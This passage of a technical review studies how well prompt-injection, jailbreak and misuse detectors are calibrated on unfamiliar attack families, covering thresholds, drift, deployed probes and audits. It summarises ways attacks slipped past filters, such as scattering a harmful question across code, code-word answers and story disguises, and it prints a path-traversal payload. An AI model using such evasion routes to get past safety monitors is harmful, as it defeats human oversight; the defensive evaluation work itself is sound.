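The judge's cut-off matters as much as the fast tier's. Lan and colleagues prioritized avoiding missed attacks and set the judge's cut-off at 0.053. On the 1,000 calibration cases, the judge then missed no attacks but flagged 98.6% of the harmless cases, so sending a case to the judge was almost the same as blocking it. In the main test, the combined system blocked 41% to 46% of harmless cases at the point where it missed 1% of attacks.

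A two-tier system misses an attack when the fast tier closes it, or when the fast tier escalates it and the reviewer clears it. If the reviewer missed as few attacks in the main test as in calibration, nearly all of the system's misses came from the fast tier. In that case, a more discerning reviewer would have blocked fewer harmless cases, but the system would still have had to escalate about 92%.

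A less suspicious reviewer misses more of the attacks sent to it. At a cut-off of 0.5, the judge wrongly flagged only 13% of harmless cases but missed 17% of attacks, so 17% of attacks would go undetected even if it reviewed every case. The measured share of web attacks that reach the slow tier is likewise an upper limit on detection, because the reviewer there may still miss some of them.

### Why Jev's calibration looks so different on web requests

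Jev's ECE was 0.541 on these prompt injections but 0.08 on web requests, for both known and withheld attack families. Most of the difference comes from the mix of test cases. BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions planted in outside content, supplies 36,128 of the 47,611 cases, and all but 53 of those are attacks.

| Benchmark | Cases | Share that are attacks | Jev's ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | 36,128 | 99.9% | 0.660 |
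| PIDS-Bench | 10,868 | 49.5% | 0.167 |
| TensorTrust | 526 | 100% | 0.204 |
| NotInject | 89 | 0% | 0.045 |

BIPIA, weighted by its size, contributes 0.50 of the pooled 0.541. When almost every case is an attack, a calibrated scorer must assign almost every case a probability near 1. The web study instead weighted attacks and harmless requests equally.

Correcting for prevalence would help if Jev's scores assume that attacks and harmless cases are equally common. If 88.2% of cases are attacks, the correction would multiply the odds by about 7.5 and raise a score of 0.163, the average for Jev's missed attacks, to 0.59. But outsiders can't check that assumption, because TypeSafe has not published Jev's training data or training reward, according to *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of early studies of such models.

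Jev is less well calibrated on prompt injection even when about half of the cases are attacks, so prevalence and mix do not fully explain its calibration error. Its ECE was 0.167 on PIDS-Bench and 0.185 on another injection benchmark in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026). Deußer and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.236 on a set of only 116 prompts. Jev ranked those prompts very well (AUROC 0.982) but caught only half of the attacks at a cut-off of 0.5.

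The task probably explains this remaining difference. A string such as "../../boot.ini" is suspicious in almost any web form, but an injected instruction may be an ordinary request that someone has put in the wrong place. On chatbot moderation, Jev can be well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.034 on one benchmark of harmful prompts and 0.016 for toxicity on another. But the best cut-off also varies. For jailbreaks among real users' prompts, Deußer and colleagues got the best results at 0.85, a cut-off that would miss at least half of the injections in the 116-prompt set.

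The wording of the question may also matter. The question in the web study was broad: whether a request attempts to "attack, exploit, probe or abuse" the application. Lan and colleagues asked Jev a single fixed question about prompt injection in their main test, so we can't tell from those results how much the wording matters. On web requests, Jev ranked the withheld attacks well with all five questions that Kisielewicz and colleagues tried.

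The type of question can change the direction of the error. When Deußer and colleagues asked Jev one yes-or-no question per case, its probabilities averaged 0.47 and the correct answer was yes 52% of the time. When they asked about many labels at once, most of them rare, its probabilities averaged 0.21 and the correct answer was yes only 4% of the time. Its scores were too low when yes was common and too high when yes was rare, as one would expect from a model that has no information about local prevalence.

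Jev's good calibration on web requests therefore can't be assumed to hold for other questions or other traffic. It did not hold for all web requests either, since Jev gave most of the harmless requests in the 2007 dataset a probability above 0.5.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

An operator who doesn't trust the probabilities can instead use labelled cases to choose a threshold. Messoudi and Mansar compared three ways to limit the share of attacks among the cases that a system lets through. They tested six limits, from 5% to 50%, on 47 model-dataset combinations, including some document-filtering tasks.

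When the risk limit itself was the threshold, which would be safe with calibrated scores, the risk exceeded the limit in 42% of the settings where the result could be measured. When the threshold was chosen to meet the limit on calibration data, the risk exceeded it in 52%. This rule tends to pick a threshold that only just passes, so ordinary sampling error often pushes the risk over the limit on new data. With Learn Then Test, which accepts a threshold only when a statistical test rules out a risk above the limit, the risk exceeded it in 8%.

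Because of this caution, Learn Then Test found no acceptable threshold in 129 of 282 settings. At the error level used in the study, a 5% limit requires at least 45 calibration cases below the threshold with no attack among them. A 0.1% limit requires at least 2,302 by the same formula, yet a system that lets every request through already meets that limit if one request in a thousand is an attack.

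These guarantees assume that the traffic stays the same. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested this assumption using short user commands that a model sorted by intent. They set a threshold on English commands so that at least 95% of Jev's automatic decisions would be right. The same threshold met that target in only 8 of 51 other language and regional versions. Ordinary typing errors also broke guarantees based on clean text.

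When the change made the model less accurate, rechecking the threshold on every new batch of data met the guarantee more often than the alternatives did. But rechecking needs recent labelled cases, which are scarce for a new attack family.

### Stable coverage while more true cases go unreviewed

A guarantee over all cases can also hold while errors become more concentrated in the cases that matter most. Li and colleagues audited a lung-cancer model that came from a cohort with a higher death rate, so they corrected its scores for the lower rate among the audited patients. After the correction, overall coverage stayed at about 91%, but the conformal rule released 39% of the patients who died.

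Coverage hardly changed because one kind of error replaced another. Before the correction, the rule was wrong about 8.3% of patients. All of them survived, and a doctor would have reviewed them anyway because the rule released nobody. After the correction, it was wrong about 9.0%, and almost all of these were patients who died after being released (39% of the 22.8% who died, or 8.9% of the cohort).

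The rule's single threshold caused this shift. For each calibration patient, the rule computes an error, which is the predicted risk of death if the patient survived and one minus that risk if the patient died. It sets the threshold, q, to the 29th smallest of the 31 errors. It releases a new patient only if the predicted risk is below 1 − q and no higher than q.

With the uncorrected scores, q was so high that no patient's risk fell below 1 − q, the cut-off for release. The correction lowered everyone's predicted risk, which reduced the errors for survivors, who made up about three quarters of the calibration patients. As a result, q fell and the cut-off rose. Some of the patients who died had low predicted risks and were now below the cut-off.

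Of the released patients, 15% died, compared with 23% of the whole cohort, so they were not much safer than average. Releasing the same number of patients at random would have released about 58% of those who died. The result also depended on which patients were in the calibration set. In one in twenty random splits, the rule released 77% or more of the patients who died.

Li and colleagues set separate thresholds for deaths and survivors, which sent nearly every patient to review. The scarcity of labelled deaths, which they blame, is only part of the reason. When they enlarged the calibration set from 31 patients to 61, the chance of having too few deaths to set a threshold fell from 77% to 1%, but the rule still sent 85% of patients to review and released 7% of those who died. The model evidently also did not separate the two groups well enough for a rule to release many patients safely.

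## Evidence from later attacks and deployed filters

Researchers can also test a detector on unfamiliar attacks by training it on old attacks and evaluating it on ones that appeared later. Kisielewicz and colleagues did this on a small scale with exploits from 2025 and 2026, but the longest record comes from malware detection. Nearly all of this evidence measures detection rather than calibration.

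### Malware detectors tested on later samples

By 2018, published detectors of malicious Android apps had F1 scores of up to 0.99. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) argued that two testing mistakes had commonly inflated these scores. Some researchers trained detectors on apps newer than the ones in the test. Malware comes in families of close variants, so training on one variant can help a detector recognize many others in the test. Other researchers tested on data with an unrealistic share of malware.

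Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended that study in *TESSERACT*, using 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. They trained detectors on the 2014 apps and tested them on those from the next four years. With both mistakes corrected, the performance of well-known detectors fell by up to 50%. Prevalence hardly changed, with malware making up 8% to 12% of the apps each month, so the later losses came mainly from changes in the apps themselves.

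The labels came from antivirus programs. An app counted as malware if at least four programs flagged it and as harmless if none did. The researchers left out apps flagged by one to three programs, about 9% of the archive they sampled from, which probably made the test easier than real use.

### Quarantining doubtful predictions

Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, sought a way to identify individual predictions that an operator should no longer trust. Their method, conformal evaluation, uses statistics from conformal prediction, but the detector still classifies each app. The main detector in their tests draws a boundary between malicious and harmless apps, so its predictions for apps close to the boundary are doubtful.

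Suppose the detector labels a new app harmless. Conformal evaluation computes the share of known harmless apps that are at least as close to the decision boundary as the new app. If 3 in 100 are, the app's p-value is 0.03. If the cut-off for harmless verdicts is 0.05, the p-value falls below it and the app is quarantined until an analyst examines it.

Barbero and colleagues chose the cut-offs on apps from 2014, quarantining less than 15% of them, and then ran the system on apps from the next 48 months. One version compares each new app with a single calibration set, and another takes a majority vote across ten sets. They also tried the same procedure with the detector's probabilities in place of p-values. The table shows F1 averaged over the 48 months.

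| Version | Signal | No quarantine | Kept apps | Quarantined apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One calibration set | p-value | 0.440 | 0.762 | 0.000 |
| One calibration set | probability | 0.405 | 0.388 | 0.426 |
| Ten sets, majority vote | p-value | 0.483 | 0.950 | 0.064 |
| Ten sets, majority vote | probability | 0.455 | 0.532 | 0.410 |

An F1 of zero on the quarantined apps means that the detector would have missed all the malware among them. F1 ignores harmless apps that a detector correctly lets through, so the score doesn't support Barbero and colleagues' conclusion that the detector would have misjudged every quarantined app. The system quarantined 26 apps a day on average, or roughly a fifth of the total. Only a tenth of the apps were malware, so at least half of the quarantined ones must have been harmless.

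The poor results with probabilities are surprising, at least for the version with one calibration set, where a cut-off on the p-value amounts to a cut-off on the distance from the boundary. If the probabilities also rise with that distance, as they do under Platt scaling, some pair of probability cut-offs would quarantine the same apps. The search may have missed that pair, or the probabilities may have come from a slightly different classifier, since F1 differs even without quarantine. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that p-values contain information that probabilities lack.

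How much the data drifts also matters. Probability cut-offs worked much better on a collection of PDF files from five weeks of 2012, which changed little over that time, than on the Android apps.

Measuring distance from the decision boundary doesn't help detect attacks that a classifier confidently labels harmless. New malware that falls far on the harmless side gets a high p-value, so the system lets it through. Quarantine helped on Android because much of the new malware fell near the boundary. Biswas expects the same approach to fail for released prompt-injection detectors because the attacks they miss score close to zero.

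### Jailbreaks over ten months of 2023

Biswas also cites *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that deployed filters miss more attacks as the months pass. The study tested a research detector, a small language model fine-tuned to recognise jailbreaks. It used a partly reconstructed timeline because chatbot companies keep their users' conversations private.

Their benchmark covers February to December 2023. About 3,000 of its 3,900 jailbreaks come from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreak prompts. For each day, the researchers drew ten prompts, favouring those that were popular or quickly gaining votes, and attached harmful requests to them. Another 900 come from dated posts on other sites. Real users typed the 19,650 harmless prompts to a chatbot in the same months.

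A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The study measured these rates over 28-day windows averaging about 360 jailbreaks, so 5.5% is about 20 prompts. The JailbreakChat portion contains just 76 distinct templates, so one or two newly popular ones could account for most of the rise.

Piet and colleagues do not report calibration error, but they show that the lowest score among each day's jailbreaks drifted downward over the year. This suggests that f₁, the distribution of attack scores, was changing gradually.

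Because the change was gradual, the researchers could keep the detector accurate by retraining it each week on its own labels for the new prompts. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, this raised the share of jailbreaks caught over the whole period from 95.8% to 99.7%, the same as retraining on correct labels. But when the researchers supplied correct labels for only the first week instead of the first month, retraining on the detector's own labels lowered detection from 98.0% to 97.5% at a 1% false-alarm rate.

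Ten months may also be too short to expose the risk of self-labelling. Barbero and colleagues tested an Android detector that updated itself on its own labels, and its performance held up for 20 months before deteriorating in the last four. Wrong labels had made the detector worse, which led it to produce more wrong labels.

The retrained jailbreak detector did badly on attacks that differed sharply from those in the timeline. Piet and colleagues tested it on GCG and AutoDAN, two automated methods that search for text to add to a harmful request. Among the attacks that drew a harmful response, the detector caught 14% of those from GCG and 10% of those from AutoDAN. A second system, active monitoring, caught 79% and 51%. When a chatbot gives a harmful response, active monitoring separates the suspected jailbreak from the request, attaches the jailbreak to ten other harmful requests, and checks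 how many kinds of harm result. It can recognise an unfamiliar jailbreak because it tests the prompt's effect on a model, but the test takes too much computation to run on every prompt.

### Guardrails that adapt after deployment

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) also treats unfamiliar jailbreaks as a maintenance problem. It cites reported accuracy of up to 95% for guards such as Llama Guard, but found in preliminary tests that accuracy could drop to 12% on unseen attacks. The paper's proposed guard looks for inputs unlike its training data and learns from those it identifies as new jailbreaks. Because the researchers chose the unseen attacks, these figures show how far accuracy can fall but don't measure how quickly it declines in use.

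*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), which describes a guard that updates itself in production, points out that harmful content resembling ordinary traffic may never set off AdaptiveGuard's novelty trigger. AdaptiveGuard would then have no chance to learn from it. The novelty score in the web study had a similar weakness.

### Google DeepMind's tests of misuse probes

Developers' reports describe filters closer to the ones people encounter. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind the probes Google DeepMind now uses to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Its results come from assembled test sets, not from monitoring the deployed system.

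The researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts and multi-turn conversations. The test added prompts of up to about a million tokens, well-known jailbreaks, and "adaptive" prompts, which another model had rewritten to disguise the request as part of a story. The first five columns of results show the percentage of attacks missed.

| Classifier | Short | Long | Multi-turn | Known jailbreaks | Adaptive | False alarms, ordinary short prompts |
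|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 14 | 99 | 63 | 70 | 48 | 1.1% |
| Attention probe | 10 | 88 | 36 | 2 | 43 | 0.3% |
| Selected probe | 9 | 3 | 26 | 2 | 42 | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 9 | 6 | 14 | 9 | 21 | 0.3% |

An unfamiliar format can raise a probe's error rate as much as an unfamiliar attack can. The attention probe missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of those in long prompts, because it averages over the whole text, which gives the harmful part little weight. The selected probe instead uses the highest average within any ten-token window. Another probe that takes maximums missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Training the attention probe on long prompts also solved most of the problem, at 22 times the training cost.

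Training on a type of attack was a poor predictor of how well the selected probe detected it. The probe missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, which were in its training data, but only 2% of the known jailbreaks, which it had not been trained on.

Kramár and colleagues also combined the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe decides cases with very high or very low scores, and the larger model decides the rest. With about 8% of cases going to the larger model, the combination had a lower weighted average error than either classifier alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. The average covers all the test sets and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. It doesn't show how many attacks the probe dismissed with a low score.

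### Anthropic's classifiers and their red-teamers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers built at Anthropic, one for users' prompts and another for the chatbot's responses. In automated tests, they also stopped attacks that used strategies absent from training. Cunningham and colleagues report that red-teamers, whom Anthropic later asked to break the system, found two kinds of attack that got through. One scatters a harmful question across harmless text, for example as pieces of computer code, and has the chatbot reassemble it. The other has the chatbot answer in code words that look harmless to a classifier that reads only the response.

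Anthropic responded by having one classifier read the response together with the prompt, and later added the low-compute probe as a first stage. In 198,000 attempts on the final system, red-teamers found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. They had found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce three or four on average, and one or none about 12% of the time, so the count alone is only modest evidence of improvement.

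Cunningham and colleagues also tested a probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had not used for training. At a threshold that flagged 0.1% of ordinary chatbot conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. Splitting the data by red-teamer gives a better test than splitting it at random, but different red-teamers may well use the same methods.

The published refusal rates are also hard to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system, which refused 0.05% of production traffic, with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues measured on 5,000 conversations (about 19 extra refusals). But when Cunningham and colleagues implemented the older design themselves, it refused 0.073%, so most of the apparent improvement comes from a different baseline. A refusal rate also counts both attacks and false alarms, so it doesn't show recall or the exact false-alarm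 rate.

### OpenAI's and Reflection AI's monitors

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, from March 2026, describes a two-stage monitor for cyber misuse. A fast classifier decides whether content concerns cybersecurity, and if it does, a reasoning model judges how dangerous the response is. Screening by topic should work well against new attack methods on a familiar subject, but a request that hides its subject could still bypass the second stage. The card's description of the monitor gives no recall or false-alarm rate for either stage. The safety scores printed nearby measure the chatbot's own answers to deliberately difficult prompts. OpenAI's account of its path to Astra describes additional classifiers, for GPT-5.6 and later models, that read the model's internal activity.

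In Reflection AI's *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) evaluate the probe that guards the company's Beam model. They split agents' sessions into short chunks, each containing a single request, action or explanation. With a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for a language model reading the text.

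A language model also supplied the labels, by working through a fixed set of policy questions. A chunk received no label if the model's uncertain answers could lead to different verdicts. The 93.1% therefore describes fairly clear cases, while a monitor for dual-use work is likely to struggle with uncertain ones. In a replay of attacks that the security company Gray Swan had adapted to Beam, the probe cut the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. Attackers in a replay can't respond to the probe. Gray Swan had also supplied material for the training data, so these attacks may not have differed much from those the probe was trained on.

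None of these figures from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Reflection AI measures calibration by attack family.

### Missed attacks without labels

Detection rates calculated from a filter's own logs are usually too high. Suppose a service receives 10,000 attacks in a month and its filter escalates 6,000, all of which reviewers confirm. Of the 4,000 that it closes, 100 are later discovered through complaints. The logs then contain 6,100 known attacks, so the filter appears to have caught 98% of attacks when it caught 60%. If a new attack family cuts the number escalated to 3,000, the operator sees fewer confirmed attacks but cannot tell from that drop whether there were fewer attacks or the filter missed more of them.

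Calibration is even harder to check from logs, because reviewers mostly label high-scoring cases. In the three-band example, the low band's stated probability was ten times too low for the new family. If the operator closes every case in that band without review, there are no labels to reveal the error. A random audit of closed cases could reveal it, but the audit has to be large when attacks are rare.

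Malware researchers can get independent labels more easily because apps stay available after release, and antivirus companies can label them without relying on the detector under test. For chatbots, active monitoring can supply some of these labels. Piet and colleagues found that 57% of the jailbreaks their retrained detector missed had produced a harmful response, and active monitoring caught three quarters of those. More than half of the missed jailbreaks would still have had no label, mostly because they had produced no harmful response and so did not trigger the monitoring.

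## How to check calibration on a family the scorer was not built for

An operator's logs rarely contain the attacks that a scorer closed, so checking a scorer on new families requires a withheld-family test before deployment and an audit of closed cases afterwards. The test below extends the protocol of Kisielewicz and colleagues to address weaknesses that they or others have reported.

### Defining the families first

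An evaluator should define the attack families in writing before any model scores them. An evaluator who has already seen the scores can split one missed family into several easier ones, because a scorer trained on two encodings of an attack may well catch a third. Withholding one encoding from training, and then all of them, shows how much the result depends on how the families are defined.

The plan should also define what counts as one case. Biswas scored indirect injections only inside a host document, because detecting a bare instruction is a different task. The plan should define failure too, for instance as more than 10% of a family scoring below 0.05. Seven families and four measures give 28 results, and at the usual 5% significance level one or two of them will show a change by chance. Kisielewicz and colleagues therefore named three primary comparisons in advance, corrected their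 significance levels for the number of tests, and treated everything else as exploratory.

Someone then has to read a sample of the data, because both the normal traffic and the test attacks can be faulty. In SR-BH 2020, a public collection of web requests, most of the traffic comes from one client that ran a vulnerability scan, and 46% of that client's requests labelled normal carry an attack payload. A threshold set on such traffic would be far too high. Kisielewicz and colleagues' first conversion of scanner templates into test attacks replaced parts of some attacks with random text and counted plain page requests as attacks. On that version, Jev escalated 88% of the recent exploits instead of 98%.

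### Withholding, splitting and retraining

The evaluator removes one attack family at a time from the data used to train the scorer, fit the recalibration map and set thresholds. Even a partial leak makes the scorer look better calibrated on new families than it is. In the three-band example, the map gave the middle band a probability of 0.18 when the correct value for the new family was 0.90. If the new family had supplied a tenth of the calibration attacks, the map would have given that band 0.53, cutting the error by about half.

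Each labelled case should be used for only one purpose. Li and colleagues divide their patients into three groups, one to correct the scores, one to set thresholds and one to test the decisions, because reusing labels makes the results look too good. Separate groups require more labelled cases. They calculate that when 22.8% of patients die, a group of 55 has a 90% chance of including at least nine deaths, the fewest that their rule with separate thresholds can use at α = 10%. If one case in 1,000 is an attack, a group needs about 13,000 randomly chosen cases to have the same chance of including at least nine attacks.

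Variants of one attack belong in the same split, or the test will contain near-copies of the training attacks. Kisielewicz and colleagues reduce each payload to a skeleton by decoding it until it stops changing, converting it to lower case and replacing every run of non-alphanumeric characters with one space. The strings "../../etc/passwd" and "%2e%2e%2fetc%2fpasswd" then have the same skeleton. But they used skeletons only for confidence intervals and split the data by exact text. Their harmless requests also overlap, with 68% of those in the test set sharing a host, method and path with a training request. An evaluator can avoid both problems by assigning each skeleton and each host to a single split.

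Three training runs are too few to show how much results vary between runs. ModernBERT's three main runs gave 53% to 59% of withheld path traversal attacks a probability below 0.05, and five of the seven later runs fell outside that range. This isn't surprising, because if runs differ only by chance, the next one falls outside the range of n earlier ones with probability 2/(n + 1), which is 50% for three runs and 18% for ten.

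Detectors that compare prompts with stored examples should also be retested with fresh draws of those examples. Tehabsim and colleagues ran the jailbreak detector MTK with about 50 random seeds. The released seed ranked first in average AUROC on three of the four language models and second on the fourth, so results from that seed alone would have been too optimistic.

### Controls for shortcuts

A scorer can detect a withheld family for reasons unrelated to the attack. One way to check for this is to pair each attack request with a benign request that is identical except for the attack. A scorer that flags both has learned the form of the request rather than the attack, as ModernBERT did after training on older exploits.

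A second control, like the format control in the web study, is a classifier that never receives the attack content. If this classifier separates attacks from harmless traffic better than chance, the evaluator should rebuild the test set before testing anything else.

The third control is to withhold whole datasets, because a dataset's formatting can give away its label, as Fomin found. This control doesn't help if every example of a family comes from one dataset, because withholding the dataset also withholds the family, and the absence of either could explain a drop in detection.

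Twins cannot always be made, because a file upload or a login bypass often has no separate attack value to replace. Kisielewicz and colleagues so also searched 64,068 ordinary requests for ten patterns that trigger firewall rules, such as "../" or a quotation mark beside a database keyword, and found 503 harmless matches. With thresholds meant to escalate 5% of harmless traffic, Clef escalated 8.2% of these matches and the n-gram model 33.5%. Because the requests come from real users, these rates also indicate how much extra review work unusual traffic would cause.

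### Reporting each family beside the known ones

The report should give the same measures for the known families and for each withheld one, because averages hide differences between families. ModernBERT's average AUROC on the three main withheld families was 0.959, but on path traversal alone it was 0.889.

The basic display is a reliability diagram, which plots the share of attacks in each score bin against the bin's average score. A calibrated scorer's points lie on the diagonal, and attacks that the scorer confidently misses raise the points at the low end above it. Both sets of families need to be plotted at the same stated prevalence, because their test sets contain different numbers of attacks. Giving attacks and harmless cases equal total weight works well. At a prevalence of one attack in 1,000, by contrast, the scorer gives the low band of the three-band example a probability of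 0.00001 when the correct one for the new family is 0.0001, and that tenfold error is too small to see on a plot.

The share of confident misses belongs beside the diagram, along with the cut-off used to define them. The error on attacks alone is a poor substitute, because even a useless scorer can get a perfect value.

The last measure is the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm budget, together with the false-alarm rate on separate harmless traffic. The threshold's precision depends on how many calibration cases score above it. With k cases above it, the true false-alarm rate typically differs from the budget by a fraction of about 1/√k, or a third when k is ten. A 5% threshold set from 200 prompts and a 0.1% threshold set from 10,000 both have ten cases above them. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that with a 5% budget and 200 calibration prompts, chance alone can raise the true false-alarm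 rate to about 9%.

Tied scores also need a rule. The OWASP Core Rule Set gives whole-number scores, and when Kisielewicz and colleagues placed Log4Shell payloads in request headers, most scored exactly 5, which was also the threshold. The rule set escalated about two thirds of the payloads, but whether it escalated the tied ones depended on the tie-breaking rule.

### Removing sampling noise from calibration error

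Binned calibration error is usually too high on small samples, even for a perfectly calibrated scorer. If a bin holds 20 cases that each have a 0.3 probability of being an attack, it will often contain four or eight attacks instead of six, and the calculation counts the difference as miscalibration. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) found in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* that this bias is largest for perfectly calibrated models.

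Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, analyse a correction that meteorologists had proposed earlier. It subtracts from each bin's squared gap the amount that chance would produce:

squared error = Σ (n_b/n) × [(p_b − y_b)² − y_b(1 − y_b)/(n_b − 1)]

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b, n is the total number of cases, p_b is the average score in the bin, and y_b is the share of cases in the bin that are attacks. Take a bin of 20 cases with an average score of 0.30 and eight attacks. The squared gap is 0.010 and the correction is 0.4 × 0.6/19 = 0.013, so the bin gives no evidence of miscalibration. With 2,000 cases and the same average score and share of attacks, the correction would be only 0.0001, and nearly all of the squared gap would remain. The square root of the sum over bins is on the same scale as a probability.

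Without the correction, the squared calibration error is too high, on average, by the number of bins divided by the number of cases, times the average of p(1 − p). That average is 1/6 for a perfectly calibrated scorer whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 15 bins, such a scorer would appear to have a root-mean-square calibration error of about 0.09 on 300 cases and about 0.009 on 30,000. Withheld families are often much smaller than the known ones combined (Log4Shell had 104 test attacks), so an uncorrected comparison can show a higher error on the withheld family even when the scorer is equally well calibrated on both.

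Roelofs and colleagues also found less bias when every bin holds the same number of cases than when every bin covers an equally wide range of scores. Their alternative measure uses as many bins as possible while the observed rate still rises from each bin to the next. This suits familiar data, but a new family can break the rising pattern, which the debiased formula does not assume. In the three-band example, the correct probability for the new family falls from 0.90 in the middle band to 0.83 in the high band.

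Bins can also hide calibration error, because scores that are too high cancel out scores that are too low in the same bin. Kumar and colleagues measured an error of about 0.02 for an image classifier when they used 15 bins, and at least twice that when they used finer bins. Reporting the error at two bin counts shows whether this is happening.

Confidence intervals have to account for attacks that are variants of the same payload. An ordinary bootstrap resamples attacks individually, so it treats 50 encodings of one payload as 50 independent pieces of evidence. A cluster bootstrap draws all variants of a payload together. For ModernBERT's rise in confident misses, this widened the 95% interval from 20.0–21.6 points to 18.9–23.2 points. The new interval is about 2.7 times as wide, which is what an ordinary bootstrap would give with about a seventh as many attacks.

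### How many attacks and how many families

A perfect result on a few attacks is weak evidence of a high detection rate. If a scorer detects all n attacks in a test, the lower end of the exact 95% interval for its detection rate is the value L for which Lⁿ = 0.025. Jev's nine detections out of nine give L = 66%. To reach a lower bound of 95%, a scorer would have to detect 72 of 72 attacks, or 109 of 110. The attacks must also be independent, not variants of one another.

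An estimate of how often the scorer will fail on other families must count each family once, however many attacks it contains. If a scorer passes on all seven withheld families, the failure rate among families could still be as high as 41%, even if the seven were a random sample of all families. At that rate, seven passes in a row would happen about 2.5% of the time (0.59⁷ ≈ 0.025). Bringing the upper bound below 10% by the same standard would take 36 families without a failure.

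The families in a test are also not a random sample. Researchers choose families with enough public examples, and attackers keep using whatever gets through. The 41% is therefore better read as a minimum level of doubt than as a forecast.

### Auditing closed cases

Suppose that, after deployment, one case in 1,000 is an attack from a new family and the scorer closes 65% of these attacks, as ModernBERT's conformal rule did with path traversal. In a million cases, it closes 650 attacks among about 990,000 closed cases, or roughly one in 1,500. A reviewer sampling closed cases at random would need to check about 15,000 to find ten of these attacks. If the new family made up only one case in 10,000, the reviewer would need to check about 150,000.

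Ten attacks still give only a rough estimate. The 95% interval around a count of ten runs from about 5 to 18, so the scorer could be closing from 310 to 1,200 attacks per million cases. If reviewers confirmed the 350 escalated attacks, the share of attacks closed would be between 47% and 77%. A reviewer who wrongly calls one harmless case in 1,000 an attack would also add about 15 false finds to the ten real ones, so a second person should check every find.

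Stratified sampling divides the closed cases into groups, or strata, and reviews a larger fraction of the groups that seem likelier to contain attacks. Each find then counts for the number of cases it represents:

estimated attacks closed = Σ (cases in stratum ÷ cases reviewed) × attacks found

ModernBERT, for example, escalated 35% of path traversal attacks at a 1% budget and 56% at a 5% budget. For an operator with a 1% budget, the 40,000 highest-scoring closed cases would contain about 210 of the 650 missed attacks, and the other 950,000 closed cases would contain about 440. The table compares three ways to review 15,000 cases. The standard error is the typical error of the estimated total.

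| Sampling plan | Reviewed from the upper stratum | Attacks found on average | Standard error of the estimate of 650 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 610 | 10 | 210 |
| Half from each stratum | 7,500 | 43 | 240 |
| Smallest possible error | 1,870 | 16 | 190 |

The half-and-half plan finds four times as many attacks as random review but estimates the total less precisely. On average, the review finds only three or four attacks in the lower stratum, and each represents about 127 closed attacks, compared with about 5 for each attack found in the upper stratum. Without these weights, a reviewer who found 43 attacks in 15,000 cases would estimate that the scorer had closed about 2,800 attacks, more than four times the true number.

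Stratifying by score does little to improve the estimate of the total number of missed attacks, because the scorer gave most of them very low scores. A different scorer can provide better strata. At a 1% budget, Jev left only about 2% of path traversal attacks unescalated, so reviewing the 15,000 closed cases that Jev ranked highest would find nearly all of the 650 missed attacks.

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, ran two other scorers on 49 optimised attacks that had fooled the first. Llama Guard flagged 37 of them, and another moderation model flagged 46. But when an attacker optimised against two similar scorers at once, both gave scores below 0.5 on 11 of 20 prompts. The operator should therefore always review some cases that every scorer ranks low.

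### What to do once a new family is suspected

An operator who suspects a new attack family can look for unusual cases, refit the recalibration map, reweight old data or rely on a benign budget.

| Response | Labelled new attacks required | What it can correct | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty detection | None | Which cases go to review | The new attacks look unusual |
| Refitting the map | Roughly 10 to 100 | Probabilities | The mix of attacks stays the same |
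| Reweighting | None | Probabilities and conformal thresholds | Old data contain similar attacks |
| Benign budget | None | Review workload | The new attacks outrank most harmless cases |

**Novelty detection.** Some monitors test for a change in traffic as a whole. Leong's monitor compares the last 100 scores with an earlier sample and raises an alarm when the largest gap between their cumulative distributions is too big. It detected 87% of simulated shifts, after about 40 cases on average, but the shifted traffic was mostly harmful prompts. If one case in 1,000 is an attack, the attacks can move the cumulative distribution by at most 0.001, while chance alone often produces gaps of nearly 0.2 between two samples of 100. Detecting a change that small would take well over a million cases. On mixed production traffic, false alarms rose 5.4-fold until Leong reset the monitor on representative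 data.

Novelty scores for single cases avoid this dilution, but the one in the web study improved results on path traversal and slightly worsened them on Log4Shell. Sandoval and Topcu (*Regime-Conditional Verification*, 2026) instead use a classifier's internal activity to estimate how likely each of its decisions is to be wrong. Their system detected all ten simulated attack campaigns, each about a harm category the estimator was not trained on. By the formula above, that result supports a lower bound of 69% on the detection rate. A new harmful subject may also be easier to detect than a new way of disguising a familiar one.

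**Refitting the map on a few labels.** A recalibration map with one or two parameters needs few labels. If the operator only adds a constant to the log-odds, the standard error of that constant is at best about 1/√a, where *a* is the number of labelled attacks. With ten attacks, the corrected odds could be wrong by a factor of 1.9 in either direction, and with 100 by a factor of 1.2.

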